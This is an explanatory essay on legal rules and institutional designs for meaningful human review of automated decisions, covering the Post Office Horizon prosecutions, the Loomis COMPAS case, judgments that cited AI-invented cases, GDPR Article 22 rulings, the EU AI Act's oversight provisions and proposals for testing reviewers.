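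Criminal courts took so long to discover the problem partly because many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge or prison, so nobody tested the evidence at a trial. Those who fought the charges had to request records without knowing what existed. Each court also heard about only one branch. The civil claim brought hundreds of branches together, with funding for experts to examine Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over.

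### Would a stricter rule have helped?

The legal presumption that computers are reliable may be less to blame for the Post Office convictions than its critics suggest. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on the Post Office Scandal blog, says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. It could still have mattered by sparing prosecutors the need to prove that Horizon worked. But the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because of what the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose, and those failures would have been serious under any rule of evidence.

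Section 69 was also easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, because the detective was familiar with them. A Post Office manager could presumably have vouched for Horizon in the same way. In the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, the Post Office obtained convictions using an earlier accounting program, Capture, and it has opposed the first appeal against one of them. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. If they were unsafe, the stricter rule did not protect those defendants.

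Some proposals go beyond restoring section 69. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British academic project on AI in criminal justice, proposed putting the burden on the prosecution, requiring disclosure of error records and matching scrutiny to the type of system. Disclosure seems the most important, because a defendant with the error records can challenge the evidence even under the present rule.

The Ministry of Justice accepts that courts should not take digital evidence on a "no questions asked" basis. But computer evidence now includes everything from phone messages to bank records, and the ministry worries about delay if prosecutors have to prove that every device works. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) gives the text of a compromise that a group of peers proposed in March 2026. The compromise would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if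 nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Supporters pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

Baroness Kidron, one of the sponsors, asked in the debate how people could contest a computer's output without access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament. The amendment left much of the answer to court rules. It would also have done little for people who did not challenge the evidence because they did not know the software might be at fault.

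The peers withdrew the amendment after the government promised to deal with the issue through the rules of criminal procedure. The committee that writes those rules discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked, according to its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026). The committee approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft concerns compliance with existing hearsay law, under which a party may have to prove that the information people entered into a computer was accurate. Enforcing that law would help courts notice a clerk's typing mistake but might not expose a fault in the program.

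The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not include even this change. Most of these rules took effect on 5 October. They amended several parts of the criminal rules but did not change the part on hearsay. Neither they nor the withdrawn amendment removed the presumption. Courts' own systems can also go wrong. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to the cover-up of a bug in the court service's software that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

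American federal courts have considered a test closer to the one for expert witnesses. Draft Rule 707 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025) would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert and the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee held the proposal back for more study in May 2026. The rule would not have helped defendants challenge risk scores at sentencing, because the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply there.

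### A secret score with a warning attached

In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS risk scores that rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge mentioned the assessment when refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

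In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not get a fair hearing if the defence could not examine the formula behind his COMPAS score, and that a score based on other people's behaviour could not produce an individual sentence. He also objected to COMPAS's use of gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the score came from public records and Loomis's own answers, which he could check and correct, and that the sentence was still individual because the judge had considered other information too. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court accepted the use of gender because it made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on gender in sentencing.

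The ruling bars judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and requires them to give independent reasons for the sentence. They may consider the score when deciding, for example, whether someone can be safely supervised in the community, as long as the score is not decisive. Any report containing the score must warn them that the company keeps the weights secret, that scores identify groups of high-risk people rather than particular individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS overrates the risk posed by minority defendants. At the time of the ruling, the report also had to state that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's own population.

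These warnings might make a judge more cautious, but they do not help the judge check the score. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's 8 should have been a 6. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) objected that the warnings do not indicate how strong the criticisms are, and that judges face pressure to use such tools. In the European experiment with hiring and lending professionals, a discriminatory system influenced their choices despite a similar warning.

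Access to the inputs is also less useful than the court suggested. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer in a COMPAS assessment that had counted against him at a parole hearing. As the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017, he could not show how much the mistake mattered because the weights were secret. The PSA's points are published, so anyone can work out the effect of a wrong entry, as in Jonathan Mercedes's case.

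The best argument for *Loomis* is that a judge's intuition is at least as secret as COMPAS, and that requiring judges to give independent reasons gives an appeal court something to review. But a judge can give sincere reasons that don't reveal how the score affected the sentence. If the crime and the defendant's record might justify anything from four to six years, a high score could move the judge from four years to six without being mentioned. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. An appeal court cannot observe whether a judge has relied on the score or only considered it, and the judge may not notice either.

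The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in Loomis's case is an example of deference mainly because the court let judges use a score that neither they nor the defendant could test. The court did not find that Loomis's score was wrong or that the trial judge had deferred to it too much.

### Judgments that cite invented cases

Language models have produced more obvious mistakes, including citations of cases that do not exist. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers for the losing side pointed out errors such as invented quotations. Both judges later told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a staff member had used AI and that the draft had gone out without the usual review. The evidence here is firmer than most because the judges themselves admitted that AI was used.

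A month earlier, the Georgia Court of Appeals had overturned a divorce ruling that relied on nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it, so the judge may not have used AI. Courts that let lawyers draft their orders can therefore adopt a model's mistakes without knowing that a lawyer used AI.

Elsewhere, judges have had to infer the use of AI from errors. In the South African case *FJL v TGO* (2026), parents disagreed about moving their two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge sided with the mother, who wanted them to stay. Milo (2026) reports in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* that the judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, inaccurate quotations and a non-existent case. On appeal, three judges agreed that the children should stay at the school while the father pursued a further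 appeal.

One of the three, Judge Ingrid Opperman, wrote a separate judgment about the errors. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for the non-existent case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She added that if a machine had really made the decision, this would have violated the constitutional right to a fair hearing before an independent court. She sent the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which can investigate the acting judge for misconduct. According to Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026), Opperman also wanted the judiciary to control how courts develop, buy and use AI systems.

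Quebec's Superior Court went further in a case reported in April 2026. Milo writes that it set aside an arbitrator's award because it concluded from citations of invented cases that the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision to AI. The invented citations prove that nobody checked them, but the court's inference is uncertain, because an arbitrator might reach a decision alone and then ask a chatbot for cases to support it.

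Courts faced a similar question before language models existed. In 1999 Milo, then a trainee, wrote the first draft of an arbitration award, and the losing company later complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint. The arbitrator had told Milo what to write and then substantially revised the draft, and the parties had agreed that an assistant would do substantive work. The court's test was whether the arbitrator had exercised independent judgment. The same test could apply to a judge who uses a language model, but a court would need the saved prompts and drafts to learn what the judge asked the model to do, because a model, unlike a trainee, can't testify about its instructions.

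### What an appeal can detect

An appeal court normally sees the case file and the judgment but not the steps between them, so it can detect some of a language model's mistakes much more easily than others.

| Problem in a draft judgment | How someone could discover it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | Anyone can search for it |
| A real case that does not support the point | A lawyer has to read it |
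| A missing argument | The party who made the argument may notice |
| A conclusion the judge adopted without thinking it through | Someone needs a record of how the judge used the draft |

Invented cases are the easiest problem to find, which may be why most known examples involve them. If models stop inventing cases, or software checks every citation automatically, courts will lose their main clue that a judge has relied too heavily on an AI-written draft. Judges could then defer more to AI, and it would be harder to detect.

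Even an obvious mistake can go uncorrected if nobody appeals. In the family and small-claims courts, many people have no lawyer to check the citations, and an appeal may cost more than the claim is worth. The winner also has less reason than the loser to look for errors. If someone does appeal, the court may leave the result unchanged because it reaches the same conclusion for its own reasons, as in *FJL v TGO*. The parties then have a decision that a human has reasoned through, but only after paying for another hearing.

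Suing a judge for relying on AI is unlikely to work in the United States. The law professor Eugene Volokh reported for Reason in August 2026 on *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a litigant claimed that a Nevada state judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling. The litigant argued that this was not a judicial act, so the judge lost the usual immunity from lawsuits. The federal court dismissed the case. It held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and that immunity applies even when a judge acts maliciously or exceeds their authority.

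The court held only that the lawsuit would fail even if the allegation were true. It did not find that the judge had used AI. The litigant could still raise the complaint on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings. Immunity also protects judges from damages for rejecting a model's draft, so the ruling gives them no financial reason to follow AI rather than override it. But the case ended before the litigant could demand any records, which removed one way of finding out what happened.

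### Rules for judges who use language models

Most courts' rules allow some use of AI and make the judge responsible for the result. Interim guidance for the American federal courts, issued in July 2025, advises judges and staff to check AI output and warns against delegating core judicial functions to it. In England and Wales, guidance updated in October 2025 makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name and recommends against using AI chatbots for legal research. According to that guidance, judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a litigant may never learn that AI wrote the first draft.

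India's Kerala High Court adopted a stricter policy in July 2025. It bans judges in the state's district courts from using AI to reach findings or decide cases. Courts must also record each use of AI, including the tool and how a person verified the result. These records could help with the last problem in the table, which readers of a judgment can't detect. But they depend on judges and staff reporting their own use, and those who paste an AI draft into a judgment without checking it have the most reason not to report it.

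Parties to an arbitration can agree in advance to give AI a larger role. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. As Milo describes it, the system summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy before it drafts an award. This means the people who know the dispute best can catch a missing argument before it affects the decision. A trained human arbitrator then reviews and finalises the draft, and at that stage the parties again depend on how carefully one person reads it.

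## What makes human review real: legal tests and institutional designs

Legislators can easily require a person to review an automated decision, but courts and regulators find it harder to establish whether that person did more than sign it. Meaningful human oversight is review by someone who has the authority, competence, information, time and incentive to change the outcome. European legal tests cover some of these conditions, and researchers have proposed ways for institutions to secure the others.

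### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

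The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) gives the example of a university that uses software to recommend applicants but leaves the final choice to an employee. Article 22 might not apply, even if the employee approves every recommendation without reading it. European data protection regulators tried to close this gap in 2017 with guidance that calls for a reviewer with the "authority and competence to change the decision".

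In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from Schufa, the German credit referencing agency. The court rejected Schufa's argument that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision.

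An essay on Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out two arguments behind the ruling. The first is that the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The second is that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would weaken the applicant's rights, because Schufa would not have to explain its scoring and the lender would probably be unable to.

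According to the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which protects people even if they never object. Under Robodebt, by contrast, a debt stood unless the person challenged it. The ruling did not settle whether Schufa had broken the law. Michalsons, another law firm, explains that the case went back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

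The CJEU gave no percentage for "draws strongly", and a percentage would not work well. Suppose two lenders each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Staff at one lender read only the score. Staff at the other study bank statements and would have refused 90 of those 95 without the score. Only the first lender clearly draws strongly on the score, and a court could tell them apart only by learning what each does when the score and the bank statements disagree. The test also makes the scoring agency's legal position depend on how lenders use its scores, which it may not know.

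A lender can still avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the decision. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the employee must actually consider the case, because a merely apparent intervention does not count.

Dutch courts had to decide whether human review was real when Uber closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the software's warnings, and that two team members had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021, a district court in Amsterdam accepted that the decisions were therefore not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the human involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Among other things, Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had. Under this ruling, a company that relies on human review to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR has to show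 what its reviewers did, and showing that two of them agreed is not enough.

### A duty to explain the result

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK. CK had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, although her credit score was good. She complained to the data protection authority, and the dispute reached the CJEU, which ruled in February 2025.

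The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

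An explanation like that would have helped Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner who found a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment but could not show how much it mattered. The CJEU also treated trade secrets differently from the Wisconsin court in *Loomis*, which let the company keep its weights secret. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a company that claims secrecy must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see.

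### What the AI Act requires of reviewers

The EU's AI Act avoids the problem with "solely" because its human oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, whether the software decides or only advises. These include systems for credit scoring and for deciding who gets public benefits, as well as some that help judges research and apply the law.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording in five paragraphs. The first requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The second states that oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the provider, usually the developer, has met the Act's other requirements. The third matches the amount of oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The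 provider must build the safeguards into the system or specify safeguards for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable reviewers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Earlier cases and experiments suggest where each ability could fall short.

| Clause | Reviewers must be able to | Why this may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and spot anomalies | One loan officer sees too few cases to notice a pattern |
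| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | A warning did not stop a biased system from influencing recruiters and lenders |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | A COMPAS rank looks like a probability but is not one |
| 4(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Polish clerks could do this but changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles |
| 4(e) | Stop the system safely | Stopping it does not recall letters already sent |

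The fifth paragraph sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, so it may not apply where a false match could do the most harm.

Article 14 mainly concerns what the system allows human reviewers to do. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But neither article sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* objects that the clause on automation bias makes providers responsible, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people work. The clause would also be hard to enforce, because a regulator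 can check that the manual contains a warning but can't easily prove that a caseworker was unaware of the bias when making a particular decision.

### Later deadlines and older systems

These duties should have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In July, an amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leads to these dates:

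| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New stand-alone system, such as a credit score | 2 December 2027 |
| New system built into a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system for private organisations | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older system for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A system is "older" if it was on the market or in use before the relevant date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that a provider only needs to have lawfully supplied one unit of a given type and model by then. A bank could therefore run an old credit model for years without meeting Article 14, as long as nobody significantly changes its design, which gives banks a reason to leave a flawed model unchanged. The regulation's 2030 deadline covers only high-risk AI systems intended for public authorities,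 although the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes it as covering any type of AI system intended for them.

The amendment left Article 14 unchanged but weakened a related duty on training. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They will still need competent reviewers for high-risk systems once Article 26 applies. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main European test of whether a human review is real.

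### Canada's graded rule

Canada's federal government decides in advance which automated systems require a person to take part in decisions. Its directive on automated decisions assigns each system to one of four levels, according to how serious and how reversible its effects are. At the two lower levels, software may decide without direct human involvement. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that, in the 2021 version, people must intervene during the process and make the final decision at the upper two levels.

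A Canadian agency therefore knows from the start whether it needs reviewers, while under the GDPR the answer may depend on how the reviewers behave. The Canadian rule also saves staff time on minor decisions that an agency can easily reverse. But an agency can meet the requirement that a person make the final decision by having someone sign whatever the software proposes. The Dutch appeal court was stricter on this point because it looked at what the reviewers contributed. The Canadian directive also covers only the federal government, so it does not help people refused by private lenders.

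### Whether to rely on reviewers at all

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted only fully automated decisions, others stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's output, and the strictest required meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them are flawed because most research suggests that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies require.

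In Green's view, this leads to a second flaw. The promise of a human reviewer makes a faulty or controversial tool seem acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. When the tool fails, agencies and vendors can blame the caseworker who was supposed to catch the error. Elish's argument about moral crumple zones is similar, but Green applies it to the decision to adopt the tool.

Green does not want to hand the decisions to software or ban it from government. The proposal is for institutional oversight in two stages:

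1. The agency explains in writing why the tool suits the decision, and provides evidence that it improves officials' decisions and that the planned human oversight works.
2. The agency publishes this justification and may not use the tool until the public has had a chance to review it and a democratic process has approved it.

The evidence for the first flaw is more mixed than Green's summary suggests. Hotline workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores when the scores were wrong, and loan evaluators who saw an algorithm's reasons became better at choosing when to override it. These results still support Green's remedy, because if reviewers succeed in one office and fail in another, an agency needs evidence from its own office.

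The second flaw is harder to establish, because nobody can observe which tools an agency would have rejected if it could not promise a human reviewer. *Loomis* illustrates the argument, since the Wisconsin court accepted a secret score partly because a judge made the final decision. Robodebt is a counterexample. Officials went ahead while removing most of the human checks, so they did not need a reviewer to make the scheme look acceptable.

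Defenders of human review can reply that even weak reviewers correct some mistakes that would otherwise stand. Hypothetical figures for a benefits agency show that this can be true without answering Green's argument.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Tool alone | 200 |
| Tool with reviewers | 170 |
| Caseworkers without the tool | 120 |

An agency that already uses the tool should keep its reviewers, because they prevent 30 wrong decisions. But caseworkers do better without the tool, so an agency that is still choosing should not buy it. The reviewers do harm only if the agency chooses the tool over caseworkers alone because reviewers will check it. Green's first stage would require the agency to compare those two options.

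Green's procedure could itself become a formality, because the agency writes the justification. The Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed, although government lawyers had already advised that it was. Publishing the proposal would have given outside lawyers a chance to object, but only if it had described the averaging. Laux adds that evidence of safety is easier to assess than evidence of fairness. People agree that fewer deaths are better, but an agency can choose a measure of fairness that suits its tool and present the result as settled.

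American courts could give agencies a reason to test their AI systems. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) counts 3,611 uses of AI reported by federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes that judges defer to an agency's use of AI only after verifying that the agency has audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and a large enough change to the model would require a new legal process. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, which would take less work than examining each one. But judges might check only that an audit exists, and Caputo criticises existing administrative law for much the same habit of substituting procedure for substance. The proposal therefore depends on whether judges, or experts who advise them, can recognise a bad audit.

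### Designing for reviewers who may fail

Laux assumes that reviewers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and borrows a remedy from democratic theory. Democracies separate powers and hold regular elections because they do not assume that officials are trustworthy, and citizens can trust the government more as a result. Laux calls the equivalent for AI "institutionalised distrust".

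The design involves first-degree overseers, such as a judge with a risk score, who can affect the original decision, and second-degree overseers, such as an auditor or an appeal body, who can only correct it afterwards. Laux proposes six principles, which a benefits agency might apply as follows.

| Principle | Possible use in a benefits agency | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Test whether reviewers catch errors before launch | The agency tests only easy cases |
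| Periodical mandates | Replace the outside auditor every few years | The new auditor copies the old report |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide on fraud accusations | Members follow whoever speaks first |
| Limited competence of institutions | Let more than one body audit the system | Each assumes that another has checked |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let claimants appeal and sue | Claimants never learn that software was involved |
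| Transparency | Publish how often reviewers miss errors | The agency publishes figures that nobody can interpret |

Laux expects all six to improve incentives but is less sure that they would improve competence. For example, changing auditors regularly makes it harder for a client to win them over, but also removes people who have learned how the system works. These predictions are based on reasoning rather than measurement. The EDPS also cites a study suggesting that institutionalised distrust may fail if the organisation's own norms are biased, since a new panel drawn from the same staff would share them.

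Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments, which is a weakness in the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches. Two people can still catch more errors than one if either can stop the process. Suppose each misses 30 per cent of false matches. If they work independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. But if the second person knows the first one's answer and checks only a third of the files, accepting that answer for the rest, together they miss 23 per cent. The EDPS therefore distinguishes reviews in sequence from parallel reviews, in which neither person knows what the other decided. Parallel review takes more work because both people have to read the whole file.

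### Planting errors to test reviewers

Reviewers who rarely meet an error tend to become less alert. Airport screeners face the same problem because almost no bags contain weapons. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, in which software occasionally adds a fictional weapon to an X-ray image. The screener learns immediately whether they caught or missed it, and the airport gets a record of how well its staff perform.

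A benefits agency could similarly test staff with invented claims. Some would contain a known mistake, such as another person's wages, and others would be sound, so staff could not score well by rejecting everything. The agency would have to remove the invented claims before they triggered a payment or a letter.

The results would also help it estimate how many real errors get through. If reviewers catch a share *d* of the planted errors and correct *n* real ones, the number of real errors they miss is roughly

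*n* × (1 − *d*) / *d*

Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70 per cent, and correct 140 real ones in the same period. They have probably missed about 60 real errors. But with only 40 tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 84 per cent, so they may have missed between about 27 and 110. The agency would need several hundred planted errors for a precise figure. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

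That assumption is the weak point, because managers who want good results can plant obvious mistakes, and staff may learn to recognise invented claims by their tidy paperwork. An outside auditor should therefore design the tests, preferably from errors that earlier appeals exposed. The EDPS cites research in which showing people a system's failures during training reduced automation bias, but that research concerned industrial process control, not benefit claims. Planted errors would also not have exposed the fault in Robodebt if the testers had accepted averaging as correct.

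### Monitoring overrides and review times

Overrides are easy to count, and auditors often start with them. An external audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor acknowledges that this could reflect justified trust, but questions whether officers exercise independent judgment. To find out, an auditor would need to examine the other 5 per cent of cases, including whether officers raised or lowered the assessed risk and what happened to the women afterwards.

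Unlike override rates, review times can show that a reviewer did not read a file, for example when they approve it in 30 seconds but reading it takes at least four minutes. A long review time does not prove that the reviewer read the file, because they may have left it open while doing something else. Staff have a reason to do this once they know that managers measure time.

Targets for overrides would be worse. Virginia's pretrial officers got around a 15 per cent limit on overrides by changing the inputs, and a minimum would presumably encourage staff to override sound recommendations just to meet it. Monitoring can also increase deference. The EDPS reports that some managers at Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to profiles because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A better arrangement would give the override figures to an auditor who looks for patterns across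 the office and has no role in rating individual staff.

An auditor could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. New Jersey's judges and Poland's clerks had to explain only their disagreements, which made agreement the easier choice. Asking for reasons for agreement too would reduce some of that difference in effort, though staff could respond with stock phrases such as "file reviewed, no concerns".

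### Time and authority to disagree

Reviewers need time set aside for review. The EDPS notes that the amount depends on the decision, and gives the example of social media moderators, who have only seconds to judge whether a post is harmful. It also cites aviation research in which time pressure made automation bias worse. There is little direct evidence on how much decisions in courts or welfare offices would improve if reviewers had more time. More time would probably not help a reviewer who cannot see the reasons for a score, and the professionals in the European hiring and lending experiment did not seem to lack time.

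Reviewers' authority can also exist only on paper. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades after the pandemic stopped exams. About 40 per cent of results were lower than teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, but Ofqual demanded non-disclosure agreements. Experts were available in both cases, but Ofqual did not have to act on their advice. Banks address this problem through effective challenge, which requires reviewers with enough standing to get a model changed.

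An agency can give caseworkers real authority to disagree with the software by letting their overrides take effect at once. A manager who wants to restore the software's answer would then have to give reasons. This makes it harder to punish disagreement quietly, but it also lets biased or careless overrides through, so the agency would still need to check a sample of them. It must also stop rewarding staff for the volume of cases they process. The EDPS reports that Robodebt staff often processed notices without proper review because internal targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

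### Independent appeal

Appeals bring in the claimant, who often knows which fact is wrong. They can also expose a faulty method, although Robodebt's tribunal rulings changed little for people who had not appealed. To avoid this failure, an appeal system would need to give the claimant the reasons and the data before the appeal deadline. The person hearing the appeal would need to work outside the agency and start from the evidence rather than the score. The agency would need to suspend debt recovery until the appeal ended. If the ruling exposed a fault in the method, the agency would also have to find and correct other cases with the same fault, including those of people who never complained.

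Even a good appeal system reveals little about errors in the cases of people who do not appeal. The EDPS suggests reviewing a sample of decisions, with more intensive checks where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claimants appeal and 20 win. The agency might report that 40 per cent of appeals succeeded, or that 2 per cent of all claimants won an appeal, but neither figure is the error rate. If a random check of 100 of the other 950 decisions finds ten wrong, about 95 of the people who did not appeal probably have a good case. Because sampling happens after the decision, it cannot prevent the initial harm, and it helps people outside the sample only if the agency acts on the pattern it finds.

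### One benefits office against the checklist

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sarah Sterz and colleagues: reviewers need a means to intervene, access to relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It adds recommendations on working conditions, time, training, audits and feedback from the people affected.

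Imagine a city benefits office whose model flags 1,800 housing benefit claims a week for possible suspension. Six caseworkers each spend 25 hours a week on these flags and can cancel any of them. The office tells the public that a human reviews every case.

| Condition | What the office provides | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | A button that cancels the flag | Yes |
| Relevant information | A risk score with no reasons | No |
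| Agency to override | A manager must approve each cancellation | Doubtful |
| Fitting intentions | Team targets for money saved | No |
| Enough time | 5 minutes for a check that takes 20 | No |
| Training | An hour on how to use the screen | No |
| Audit | A monthly count of cancellations | No |
| Feedback from claimants | Complaints go back to the same team | No |

All four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions are necessary, so the button does not make up for the missing information. A human reviews every case only in the sense that someone opens the file. If a claimant lost their housing benefit and sued under Article 22, the office would have trouble showing that its caseworkers did more than Uber's staff had.

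Some changes would be easy to make. The office could list the facts behind each flag, such as a mismatch between declared and recorded rent. It could also drop the savings target, let cancellations take effect without a manager's approval, and send complaints to an independent reviewer. Staff training could include real claims that the model had wrongly flagged.

Staff time is the main expense of proper review. At 20 minutes a claim, six caseworkers working 25 hours a week each can check 450 claims. Checking all 1,800 flagged claims would take 24 caseworkers. If the city won't hire 18 more, the office has to send fewer flagged claims for review and keep paying the others. Cutting each check to five minutes would let the six caseworkers get through all 1,800, but they couldn't check them properly.

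Before reorganising its staff around the model, the office should test whether the model finds more overpayments than random selection would. Each week for a month, caseworkers could check 225 of the highest-scoring claims and 225 randomly chosen ones, without knowing which were which. If the two groups contained similar numbers of overpayments, the office would have no reason to keep the model, however well its caseworkers reviewed the flags.
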